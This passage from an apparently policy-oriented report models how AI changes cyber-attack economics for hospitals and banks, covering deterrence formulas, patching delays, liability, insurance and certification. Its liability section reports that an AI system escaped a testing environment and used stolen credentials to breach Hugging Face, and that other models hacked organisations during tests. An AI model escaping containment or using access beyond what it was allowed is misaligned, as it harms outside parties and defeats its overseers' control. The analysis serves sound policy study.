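| The paradox needs λ above 1 | Some | Survives other breach formulas, but not other values of γ/η or β |
| Deployment is lowest at θ = λ | Baseline only | Every change to γ/η, β, ω, φ or the breach formula moves it |
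| A firm deploys some AI at every capability if λ is below μ + 1 | Baseline only | With γ = 1.5, a firm with λ = 2 and μ = 2 has a wide gap |
| The hospital should wait for a system nine times as capable as its old one | Baseline only | With γ = 0.5, a system 1.6 times as capable is enough; with γ = 3, none is |

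## What changes when attackers respond

The attackers in Choi's model behave the same way whatever the hospital deploys and however well it defends itself. Real attackers search harder when a break-in would earn them more, and give up when it isn't worth the effort. In two 2026 models that include these choices, better attack tools can raise a hospital's losses even if its own AI stays the same.

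### A race to find the flaw

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a single flaw in an AI system that a defender and an attacker both try to find. The defender prevents any harm by fixing the flaw if it finds it first, but an attacker who finds it first breaks in and stays until the defender repairs the breach. The defender chooses its capabilities first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

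Let F be the rate at which the hospital's testers find the flaw, and R the rate at which its response team repairs a breach. A rate of 1 means the job takes a week on average. The attacker chooses a search effort x, which costs c per unit, and finds the flaw at rate sx, where s is search productivity. Each week inside the system is worth V to the attacker and costs the hospital H.

The attacker wins the race with probability sx/(sx + F). This has the same form as Choi's breach probability, but with the attacker's effort where Choi put deployment. An intruder stays for 1/R weeks on average, so the attacker's expected payoff is

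(V/R) × sx/(sx + F) − cx

One more unit of effort brings in VsF/[R(sx + F)²] and costs c. For the first unit, the gain is Vs/(FR). If that is no more than c, the attacker should not search at all. The hospital therefore deters the attack if

F × R ≥ Vs/c

The right-hand side, T for short, measures the incentive to attack. If F × R is below T, the attacker searches until another unit of effort gains only what it costs, which happens when sx + F = √(TF/R). The probability of a breach is then 1 − √(FR/T), and the expected loss is

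(H/R) × [1 − √(FR/T)]

In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative example, both rates are 1, V is 4, H is 8, and s and c are 1. T is then 4, the breach probability is 50% and the expected loss is 4. If AI makes the attacker four times as productive, the formulas give a breach probability of 75% and an expected loss of 6. Each further quadrupling of productivity halves the gap between the expected loss and 8, which the loss cannot exceed because the breach probability cannot exceed 100%.

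The more productive attacker also puts in less effort, 0.75 units instead of 1, because each unit of effort finds flaws faster. A hospital that judged the threat by attackers' effort would wrongly conclude that the threat had fallen.

### Faster repair lowers the ceiling

The ceiling on the expected loss is H/R, so it depends on how quickly the hospital repairs a breach. The table applies the formula to hospitals that differ only in repair speed.

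| Attacker's search productivity | Expected loss, repair takes 4 weeks | Expected loss, repair takes 1 week | Expected loss, repair takes a quarter of a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |
| 16 | 30 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Ceiling | 32 | 8 | 2 |

Faster discovery does not lower the ceiling on expected loss. When the attacker's productivity is 4, doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate cuts the breach probability from 75% to 65%. But the expected loss is 5.2 with doubled discovery and 2.6 with doubled repair, because faster repair also halves the time intruders stay.

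Segmentation, which limits what an intruder can reach, is worth more when attackers respond. Suppose it halves both the hospital's loss and the attacker's gain from each week the attacker spends inside the hospital's system. If the attacker did not respond, the expected loss in the original example would fall from 4 to 2. In the model, where the attacker does respond, it falls to about 1.2 because the attacker also searches less. If segmentation cut the weekly loss and gain to a quarter of their original values, the attacker would give up.

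The reverse is true when the hospital gives its AI more authority. If that doubled both amounts, the expected loss would rise from 4 to 10.3, rather than doubling to 8. A hospital's own AI can therefore make it a more attractive target, so the two routes from capability to loss can reinforce each other. These cases follow from the formula, although Majumdar and Chavan do not work through them.

The extra benefit of segmentation disappears if it protects the hospital without reducing the attacker's gain. A victim's loss and an attacker's gain can be very different. Murphy and Stone (2025) report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the 2017 WannaCry attack encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, but the attackers' payment address received only about $250,000 in ransom.

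### When the ceiling fails

The ceiling applies to a single flaw. If AI gave attackers four times as many flaws to exploit and the loss per flaw stayed the same, the hospital's total expected loss would quadruple.

The model also assumes that an intruder does the same damage every week. Murphy and Stone cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data orders of magnitude faster than in similar earlier attacks. If an intruder can copy every record within an hour, cutting repair time from a week to a day will do little to protect them.

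In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the average number of exploits per flaw can grow without limit, because attackers attract more attackers while a flaw stays open. Suppose that each week the number of attackers per open flaw doubles and defenders fix half of the remaining flaws. Each week then adds as much expected damage as the week before, because half as many flaws each attract twice as many attackers, and so the average has no limit. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a few flaws that stay open for a long time can cause most of the loss.

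Repairs may also fail. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI systems attack and repair software with flaws that had no public solutions. After a change had stopped the original attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or 18%. Some of these intervals covered unfinished work, so the failure rate for finished repairs may differ. If the hospital's fixes failed 18% of the time, both its rates would fall to about 0.82. Its expected loss would rise from 4 to 5.7 and the ceiling from 8 to 9.7.

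### Deterrence can cost more than it saves

A hospital that can deter attackers may still be better off accepting some breaches. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender can buy faster discovery and faster repair, each at a constant price per unit. The next table uses one of their examples, with a price of 1.5 for discovery and 2 for repair, and adds a case where the attacker is four times as productive.

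| | Productivity 1 | Productivity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with no new investment | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Best discovery rate | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Best repair rate | 1.63 | 1.82 |
| Cost of that investment | 1.40 | 1.65 |
| Remaining expected loss | 1.63 | 2.91 |
| Total cost | 3.03 | 4.55 |
| Cheapest way to deter the attacker | 3.43 | 10.36 |

Deterring the original attacker costs slightly more than the best plan that leaves some risk, but deterring the more productive attacker costs far more than the hospital would lose by making no new investment.

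Deterrence is the best choice only if discovery costs at most H/(2T) per unit, or repair costs at most HF²/(2T²), where F is the discovery rate before any new investment. Against the original attacker, the discovery limit is 1 and the repair limit is 0.25. If the attacker's productivity quadruples, the discovery limit falls to a quarter of its old value and the repair limit to a sixteenth. Better attack tools therefore make deterrence harder to justify unless defensive tools also become much cheaper.

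The table also shows that when the attacker improves, the hospital should move its spending from extra discovery to repair. Majumdar and Chavan find a similar pattern when they vary the cost of attacking. With the cheapest attacks they tested, the best plan put all its extra money into repair and had a total cost of 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who could buy only discovery.

### Attackers' AI that weakens defences

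In this model, attackers' AI makes the search faster but leaves the defender's tools as effective as before. In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), attackers' AI both strengthens attacks and makes defensive AI less effective. For example, attackers might use AI to improve the writing in phishing emails and to test the emails against hospitals' filters.

Bono's breach probability for one attack surface, such as email, is

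q₀A / [q₀A + (1 − q₀)(1 + ESB)]

Here q₀ is the breach probability before either side uses AI. A is attack strength, which starts at 1 and rises as attackers invest in AI. B is how much defensive AI the hospital runs, S is how much useful information that AI receives, and E is the AI's effectiveness, which falls as attackers invest. A fall in E does not harm a hospital with no defensive AI, because its B is zero.

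If q₀ is 10% and the hospital's defence gives an ESB of 3, the breach probability is 2.7%. It rises to 5.3% if attackers' AI doubles the strength of attacks, and to 8.2% if their AI also halves the effectiveness of the hospital's defence.

These figures hold the hospital's defence fixed. Bono shows that if the hospital adjusts its defence to the best level, the breach probability grows in proportion to √(A/E). Doubling A and halving E quadruples A/E, which doubles the breach probability. Expected losses also double if the damage from a breach stays the same. As in Majumdar and Chavan's model, this growth slows as attackers improve, but Bono's result already includes the hospital's best response.

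Choi's model and Bono's give opposite predictions for breach rates. When a hospital's own AI doubles the damage from a breach, both models imply that a well-defended hospital spends more on defence and lowers its breach probability by 29%. In Bono's model, doubling A/E would raise the probability enough to cancel that reduction. If both happened, the hospital would have as many breaches as before but twice the expected loss, and neither change would be visible in its breach rate.

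The attacker's investment also depends on the hospital's. In Bono's simulations, attackers at first respond to more defensive AI by investing more, because they have more defence to weaken, but later invest less, because a breach becomes too hard to achieve. Bono proves that at most one equilibrium has both sides investing, provided that √(A/E) rises by less with each additional unit of attackers' AI. If the model has only one equilibrium of any kind, both sides move towards it from any starting point. A hospital that invests late would then end up in the same position as one that invested early, but would suffer more breaches on the way.

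### Ten ways in

Bono measures which side gets more from its next unit of AI with an arms-race ratio. It divides the rise in breach probability from one more unit of attackers' AI by the fall from one more unit of defensive AI. For a single surface, it equals

A′(1 + ESB)/(AES) + |E′|B/E

where A′ and E′ are the changes in A and E per unit of attackers' AI. The first part comes from stronger attacks and the second from weaker defences. Both parts grow with B, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more.

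Before either side has invested, the ratio for N equally exposed surfaces simplifies to

pN^ρ / (ES[1 + g(N − 1)])

Here p is the initial value of A′. The exponent ρ measures how much the hospital's capacity to process warnings on each surface falls as it adds surfaces. At ρ = 1, ten surfaces share a fixed capacity, so each gets a tenth. The variable g measures how much a warning on one surface helps protect the others. With full sharing (g = 1), a suspicious login to the email system helps the people watching the pharmacy system as much as a warning from the pharmacy system itself.

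The next table shows a hospital with ten surfaces and ρ = 1, whose ratio would be 0.5 with a single surface. The last two columns apply the breach formula to the earlier example, with q₀ at 10% and ESB at 3 for a single surface. In the last column, attackers' AI has doubled A and halved E.

| Sharing of signals | Arms-race ratio at the start | Chance of at least one breach | Chance after attackers' AI improves |
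|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 0) | 5.00 | 56% | 83% |
| Half (g = 0.5) | 0.91 | 34% | 68% |
| Full (g = 1) | 0.50 | 24% | 57% |

Half sharing is enough to bring the ratio below 1, where one more unit of defensive AI has more effect than one more unit of attackers' AI. Full sharing brings it back to the value for a single surface. Bono concludes that sharing completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces, but the risk of a breach still rises with the number of surfaces. A hospital with one surface has a breach probability of 2.7%, while one with ten surfaces and full sharing has a 24% chance of at least one breach, because attackers have ten chances to get in.

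The result also assumes that monitoring capacity is spread more thinly as surfaces are added. If automated monitoring covered each new surface as well as the last (ρ = 0), the ratio would stay at 0.5 with no sharing and fall to 0.09 with half sharing. Sharing therefore matters most to hospitals where a fixed number of people have to read the warnings.

Within the model, Bono proves these results about the number of surfaces. The support is weaker for a further result, that good signal sharing makes attackers abandon complex attacks on several surfaces. Its proof assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile when the hospital shares no signals and not worthwhile when it shares enough. Even if that holds, an attacker who badly wants to get into a particular hospital may switch to a simpler attack instead of giving up.

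Bono argues for two claims about settings with many defenders, but acknowledges that no model of such settings supports them. The first is that firms spend too much on private defence, because some of that spending diverts attackers to other firms. The second is that firms share too few signals with each other, because most of the benefit goes to other firms. If the first claim is right, part of the gain from deterrence in Majumdar and Chavan's model comes from diverting attackers to other organisations, whose losses the model leaves out.

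### When both sides search harder

Defenders can use many of the same AI tools as attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In their model, a system has N flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

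A × (N − D)/N

with neither A nor D above N. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defender finds as many | Usable flaws if the defender finds only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

If attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, attackers gain until each side finds half of them, and then defenders gain. While each side knows of only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It implies that losses rise and then fall as AI improves. In the other two models, losses keep rising if only attackers improve.

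The later fall depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. It requires a finite number of flaws and no new ones, although Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win even when developers add flaws, as long as defenders find them faster. For an agent that reads text, the list of possible attacks may be endless. Majumdar and Chavan prove that steady testing eventually covers every attack on a finite list, provided that repairs work and last. If longer conversations keep adding new attacks, the defender can eventually cover each one, but there may always be some that are not yet covered.

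If attackers and defenders use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws. This could help defenders, because attackers would have fewer flaws that only they know about.

Defenders also have to fix what they find. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models organisations where AI speeds up the discovery of flaws but repair capacity stays limited. Suppose a hospital learns of 20 serious flaws a week and can fix 50. It can keep up as long as AI multiplies discovery by no more than 2.5. If AI multiplies it by 4, the hospital learns of 80 flaws a week and its backlog grows by 30, at least until there are few old flaws left to find. In Faghani's model, a longer backlog also makes it easier for an intruder to spread from one system to the next.

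Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems, some of them highly connected, with discovery eight times as fast as before. On a measure of compromise that gives more weight to important systems, the score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with segmentation that weakened the connections by 60%, and 0.62 with both. Doubling repair capacity therefore left less compromise than segmentation did, although the paper's abstract suggests that segmentation can contain an attack on such a network better than faster repair alone. The simulation did not include costs, so these results do not show which is better value.

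Losses can rise even when AI speeds up attack and defence equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that if flaws arrive, attacks occur and repairs are made four times as fast, the typical number of open flaws stays the same. But the system then has four times as many flaws each year, so if attackers exploit the same share of them, successful attacks also quadruple. If only the attackers' side speeds up, the rate of successful attacks rises disproportionately.

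### Organisations that patch slowly

The last column of the table for Garfinkel and Dafoe's model describes a defender who does not keep up. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations are in this position, and that asking whether AI favours attackers or defenders in general overlooks the problem these organisations face. These "trailing-edge organisations", as they call them, have old software and too few security staff, and often take months to install updates. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

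Delays like these made two of the best-known attacks of 2017 possible. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack. The credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in March but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stayed until the end of July, taking the records of about 148 million Americans. Auditors had pointed out Equifax's patching problems years earlier.

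Most slow organisations escaped such attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by doing more of the work, letting less skilled people attack and making attackers harder to trace. AI also shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks that use it. One of the two researchers used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from public descriptions of them and the software's change history.

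Majumdar and Chavan's formula shows why the change could be sudden. Suppose a small clinic has the same discovery and repair rates as the hospital in the original example, but is worth a quarter as much to an attacker. T is then 1, the highest value at which attackers don't bother, so the clinic has no past breaches to learn from. If attackers become four times as productive, the clinic's breach probability jumps from zero to 50%, while the hospital's rises from 50% to 75%.

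Slow repair then increases the loss from each breach. In the earlier table, when the attacker's productivity is 4, an organisation that takes four weeks to repair a breach has an expected loss of 28, compared with 1 for one that takes a quarter of a week. The slower organisation loses more at every level of productivity, but its loss rises most with the first improvements in attack tools.

The main objection is that AI will help these organisations too. Murphy and Stone agree that it could, for example by keeping a list of every server, which might have revealed the application that Equifax missed. But they doubt that AI-written fixes will help slow organisations much, because a shortage of fixes is rarely the problem. Google's security researchers report that, of the flaws they found, software makers fixed 97% before the deadline for making them public. The long delay comes afterwards, while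 customers test and install the fix.

A firm might also wait until after an attack to spend money on security. Murphy and Stone reply that many firms would then compete for the same scarce specialists, and that replacing old systems takes years. There is little data to test this forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI has made attacks faster and larger, but that its effect on how often they happen is unknown. An increase in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

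Governments have nevertheless started to press firms to move faster. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agency heads of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on company boards to act within months, not years. Even on that timetable, a firm that takes two months to install an update may leave known flaws open for longer than attackers now need to exploit them.

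## Losses borne by others, and what regulation, liability and insurance can change

The people whose records attackers stole from Equifax had no say in how quickly the company installed its updates. So far the firm in Choi's model has counted only its own losses. Choi adds external loss (e), which measures the breach damage to people outside the firm as a multiple of the firm's own loss. If e is 1, a breach that costs the bank $1 million also costs its customers, partners and other outsiders a combined $1 million. Loss severity (λ) already includes regulatory liability, so e should cover only harm the bank does not pay for.

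### Two social optima

Suppose a planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses equally, could set both the bank's deployment (α) and its defence spending (d). The planner would maximise the bank's profit minus the outside losses:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × (1 + e)λαθ − d

This is the bank's own equation with λ replaced by (1 + e)λ, so the earlier formulas carry over with that one change. Once defence is worthwhile, the burden per unit of deployment is

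2√((1 + e)λθ) − 1

For the bank, with capability (θ) and readiness (μ) both 2, λ at 1.25 and e at 1, the burden rises from 2.16 to 3.47. The planner would spend 1.24 per unit of deployment on defence, compared with the bank's 0.58, and would cut deployment from 1.84 to 0.53.

A real regulator may be able to limit where a bank uses AI but not how well its security team works. The bank then keeps spending 0.58 per unit on defence, because that minimises its own costs. Its remaining expected loss per unit is √(λθ), and outsiders lose e times as much. Adding their loss to the bank's burden gives

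(2 + e)√(λθ) − 1

This comes to 3.74, so the regulator's best deployment is only 0.26. Deployment has to be lower because the bank defends each use of AI too lightly. Raising defence from 0.58 to 1.24 would cost 0.66 per unit and save the bank and outsiders a combined 0.93. If the regulator cannot obtain that saving, fewer uses are worth their total cost.

If only deployment is regulated and the bank has no AI-specific defence, the burden on society is (1 + e)λθ. As long as this burden is at most 1, the planner would not pay for defence either, so the planner and the regulator agree.

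The next table applies the formulas to Choi's four industries at capability 2. Each would deploy 4.00 with no cyber risk.

| | λ | Assumed e | Firm's choice | Planner's choice | Regulator's choice, deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 0.71 | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial firm | 1.14 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Bank | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Hospital | 2.00 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

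Choi assumed the values of e and gives no source for them. The planner would leave the bank alone if e were zero, but would allow it no AI at all if e were 1.5. Until somebody measures outside losses, a regulator cannot use the model to decide where to set policy between those two extremes.

### Too little AI and too much

The bank deploys less than half as much AI as it would with no cyber risk, but more than three times as much as the planner would choose. The no-risk level of 4.00 excludes all breach costs. The bank subtracts only the costs it pays itself, while the planner also subtracts the costs that outsiders pay. A large security discount therefore doesn't show that a firm is too cautious.

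Counting losses borne by others also narrows the range of capabilities at which deployment is worthwhile. The hospital would deploy some AI at every capability level. But with e at 1.5, the planner treats the hospital's λ as 5 instead of 2, and would want no deployment at capabilities between about 0.68 and 13.3.

The deployment paradox also persists to higher levels of capability. The bank's own deployment starts to recover at capability 1.25, the planner's at (1 + e)λ, or 2.5, and the deployment-only regulator's at about 2.8. If the bank upgraded from capability 2 to 2.5, it would increase its deployment from 1.84 to 1.96, while the planner would reduce deployment from 0.53 to 0.50.

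### What each policy changes

Policies affect different parts of the bank's decision. The effects in the table are this report's calculations from Choi's equation, not results from Choi. Profit is before any compensation to outsiders, and net benefit is profit minus outsiders' losses. The segmentation rows leave out the cost of segmentation.

| Policy | What it moves | Deployment | Bank's profit | Outsiders' loss | Net benefit |
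|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 2.91 | −1.22 |
| Mandatory defence of 1.24 per unit | d | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.84 | −0.49 |
| Deployment cap | α | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Full liability for outside losses | The bank's share of e | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Segmentation that halves the damage | λ | 2.76 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 0.73 |
| Segmentation and full liability | λ and the bank's share of e | 1.84 | 3.14 | 1.45 | 1.69 |

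With no policy, the bank's AI costs outsiders more than it earns the bank, so society would be better off without it. A mandate to spend on defence reduces the harm, but in this example no mandated rate makes the net benefit to society positive, because a rate high enough to protect outsiders also uses up most of what the bank gains.

Choi prefers rules on segmentation, least privilege and containment to spending mandates, because mandates may raise d without lowering λ. Choi regards deployment caps as a fallback for regulators who cannot improve a firm's controls.

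The table supports that ranking on net benefit, but segmentation alone does not help outsiders here. Halving the damage makes AI attractive enough that the bank deploys 50% more, and outsiders' losses rise slightly, from 2.91 to 3.09. They would fall below 2.91 only if λ dropped below about 0.48. If the bank had to keep deployment at 1.84 while it halved the damage, outsiders would lose 2.05. A regulator whose main aim is to protect outsiders should therefore combine segmentation rules with liability or a limit on deployment. Choi's proposal to let firms deploy more widely if they meet governance conditions would also need a deployment limit.

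### Negligence and strict liability

The effect of liability on deployment depends on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm to others only if it took too little care. Suppose a court expects the planner's defence of 1.24 per unit. The bank would comply, because it earns 1.35 if it does and at most 0.14 if it doesn't and has to compensate everyone. It then owes outsiders nothing and deploys 1.65, the same as under the spending mandate. A court could in principle call the extra deployment negligent too, but it would have to know how much AI the bank should use.

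Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, even if it was careful. The bank then weighs outsiders' losses in every decision and chooses the planner's deployment of 0.53. The rule also gives the bank a reason to improve its segmentation, which would lower what it owes.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI should fall under the existing American doctrine on ultrahazardous activities, which imposes strict liability. The argument rests on the view that some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever precautions a company takes. In the model, too, this remaining risk matters, because the two rules lead to different deployment only when it exists. If enough defence could remove it altogether, a careful firm would cause no outside losses, and deployment would be the same under either rule.

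### Who pays at present

In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Surnow finds that American law usually holds the attacked company responsible to its customers. Equifax's 2017 breach cost it $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. Legal consequences accounted for most of that cost, so liability can make up much of a firm's losses from a breach.

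Liability is less clear when the fault lies in another company's product. SolarWinds was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software. Surnow thinks it is unfair to punish a company that took reasonable care when its software supplier was at fault, and wants the government to decide when suppliers should pay.

The newest disputes concern AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Anthropic later said its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. According to press reports that Porcaro cites, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. These incidents are a clear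 case of external loss, since Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's tests. They differ from attacks on a firm through its own AI.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting. Lawyers expect negligence cases to depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. A company would be exposed to liability if it knew of a danger and did nothing, but might escape it if its model behaved in a way nobody expected.

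That test could give developers less reason to look for dangers if it makes them liable only for those they knew about. Strict liability avoids this problem, and so would a negligence rule that treated inadequate testing as a failure of care.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic describes liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators wants to settle the question with a law imposing civil and criminal liability on both makers and users of advanced models, to give them a stronger incentive to prevent attacks.

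Firms that suffer an AI-enabled attack are unlikely to recover their losses from an AI developer for now. 中财网's *AI黑客攻击成本仅50美元 企业损失到底谁来赔* (2026), a short Chinese news summary, describes a hacker who broke into more than 100 company websites with about $5,000 of AI credits, or roughly $50 per site. In the United States, the victims would have to prove that the developer was clearly negligent. The European Union's new product liability directive covers AI but mainly protects individuals, so it offers little help with data a company uses for business.

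### Making the developer pay

Making the AI developer liable would have a different effect from making the bank liable. Suppose the developer had to compensate outsiders for breaches of the bank's agent. Outsiders lose 1.58 per unit of deployment at the bank's present level of defence. If the developer recovered this by adding 1.58 to the unit price for every customer like the bank, the bank would deploy 0.26, the same as under the deployment-only regulator. It would have no new reason to strengthen its defence, because better controls would not lower the price it paid.

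If the developer charged less to customers with better controls, the bank would move towards the planner's choice of 0.53. But the bank knows far more than its supplier about its own permissions and segmentation. This is a reason to leave the bank liable for risks from how it uses an agent, and to make the developer liable for model faults that customers cannot find or fix.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, similarly propose that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Under their scheme, an agent's provider would be responsible for actions the user had not authorised, and the user would be responsible for knowingly giving the agent unlawful instructions.

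### Insurance

Insurance can preserve or destroy these incentives, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. If an insurer covered all the bank's own losses for a fixed premium, the bank would spend nothing on defence and deploy 4.00, as it would if cyber risk did not exist. The insurer would then face an expected loss of 10, and outsiders another 10.

If the premium instead equals the expected loss for the bank's actual deployment, defence and segmentation, the bank makes the same choices as it would without insurance. An insurer that also covers liability to outsiders, and prices it the same way, can bring the bank to the planner's optimum. To set such a premium, the insurer has to know how much authority each agent holds and how well the bank contains it, which is harder to measure than revenue or the number of employees.

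An insurance premium based on a firm's average risk would not discourage the firm from giving an agent wider access. A hospital, for example, would pay the same premium whether its agent could prescribe drugs or only read laboratory results.

Compulsory insurance also addresses the problem that a firm cannot pay more in liability than it owns. A clinic with $2 million in assets has little reason to care whether its patients suffer $5 million or $50 million of harm, since either would bankrupt it. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before operating.

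Existing insurance policies may not cover the new losses. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, Zorz (2026) interviews an insurance lawyer about gaps in coverage, including outages at AI suppliers and models that fail gradually. Where insurers do pay, 中财网 expects they may sue AI developers to recover the money. Developers would then bear part of the cost even if the victims never went to court.

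### Certifying agents

A regulator who can't observe a firm's defence directly might certify the agents the firm uses. Zhang and Xu model this for agents that act inside a customer's account on somebody else's platform, for example by shopping or booking travel. Their central question is who may decide whether the agent gets access.

If the platform decides whether an agent gets access, it can shut the agent out after the user and the agent's provider have invested in it. The platform can use that threat to claim more of the gains, so both invest too little. If the user decides, the threat is gone, but the provider still gets only a third of the benefit from making its agent safer, because it splits the net gains equally with the platform and the user.

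Under certified delegation, the platform must admit an agent whose expected harm is below a set limit and may refuse any other. Zhang and Xu compare the three rules with the best possible outcome. With their invented parameters, platform control loses 19.5% of the achievable benefit, user control loses 17.5%, and certified delegation loses 9.5%, not counting the cost of running the certification system.

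Certification beats both alternatives only when the limit on expected harm is between 0.022 and 0.047 on the model's own scale, and it works best at about 0.03. A laxer limit changes nothing, since agents would meet it anyway. A stricter one makes compliance so expensive that the benefits disappear. Even the best limit requires more investment than providers would make just to gain access, so Zhang and Xu suggest adding subsidies, bonds or reduced liability for certified agents.

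This is weaker evidence for certification as a security measure than the headline figures suggest. By Zhang and Xu's formula, lower expected harm accounts for only about 2% of the gain over platform control, and nearly all the rest comes from greater investment in useful features. Their model also uses a single quantity for investment in both usefulness and safety, so it cannot show what would happen if a provider improved one and neglected the other.

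### Flaws that many firms share

Besides the losses that breaches impose on others, firms can take too few precautions because some of the benefit goes to other firms. In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to finance, where many institutions run the same code or depend on the same supplier. A bank that finds and reports a flaw protects all of them but receives only its own share of the benefit.

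Suppose 20 banks use the same payment software, and a search for flaws in it costs $300,000 and would save each bank $100,000. The search would save the group $2 million, but no bank would pay for it on its own. Liability for breaches might not solve this, because a bank that is liable to its own customers still gains nothing from protecting the customers of the other 19.

Aldasoro and colleagues therefore call for coordinated scanning and information-sharing. They also want authorities to ensure that defenders get access to the most capable models before attackers do. These proposals differ from Choi's policies in that the spending society needs may be shared rather than done by each firm alone. A shared search could cost each of the 20 banks $15,000.

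### Competition

Choi does not model how competition could push organisations into upgrades that lower their profits, but a small extension shows how this could happen. Suppose two identical hospitals, with λ at 2, each earn 1.13 from their old systems and would each earn 0.50 from a new one with capability 2. If only one upgrades, its faster service lets it take patients worth 0.80 in profit from the other.

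| | Rival keeps the old system | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital keeps the old system | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| Hospital upgrades | 1.30 | 0.50 |

Each hospital earns more by upgrading, whatever its rival does. Both therefore upgrade, and each then earns 0.50, less than half of what it earned before. With e at 1.5, the losses each hospital imposes on outsiders also rise by a third, from 2.25 to 3.00. Both hospitals would welcome a rule that stopped either from upgrading under weak controls.

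The result depends on how many patients move. If the upgrade attracted patients worth less than about 0.63 in profit, both hospitals would keep their old systems. Patients might also prefer a hospital that has never lost their records, in which case competition would encourage hospitals to be cautious. The example shows that a race is possible in Choi's setting, but it would take data from real markets to tell whether the gain from moving first is large enough to cause one.

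Hospitals still have an incentive to improve governance when they compete. Whatever its rival did, a hospital that cut λ to 1.25 would raise its profit from the new system to 1.69, before counting the cost of the governance work and any movement of patients between hospitals. A common standard for access and containment would therefore be a better remedy than a ban on new models, if hospitals could meet it at a reasonable cost.

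### Rules that slow defenders

Strict rules can backfire when they also restrict the AI that firms use to protect themselves. After Anthropic announced Mythos, monthly security bug fixes in Firefox rose sixfold, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. They consider it essential to use such models quickly to review and repair code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Andrew Bailey, the board's chair, similarly sees significant opportunities for cyber defence but warns that firms will have to patch faster.

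Choi's equation can show how restricting defensive AI might increase outsiders' losses. Suppose defensive AI doubles the protection the bank gets from each unit of defence spending. The bank then deploys 2.26 and outsiders lose 2.53. If a rule took the defensive AI away, the bank would cut deployment to 1.84, but outsiders' losses would rise by 15%, to 2.91. A regulator who looked only at deployment would wrongly think the rule had made outsiders safer.

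Access limits have already excluded many defenders. Surnow reports that only about 50 organisations could use Mythos in its first two months, and about 200 after that, most of them large multinationals. Small and foreign firms faced better-equipped attackers without the same tools. Security researchers also complained that safeguards on the public models made those models nearly useless for their work.

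The case for limiting access to the model is that attackers can use it to find the same flaws as defenders, and a small clinic may not install the fix in time. Surnow proposes that AI companies or trusted third parties scan customers' networks without giving the customers direct access to the model. The clinic would learn of its flaws this way, but its staff would still have to repair them.

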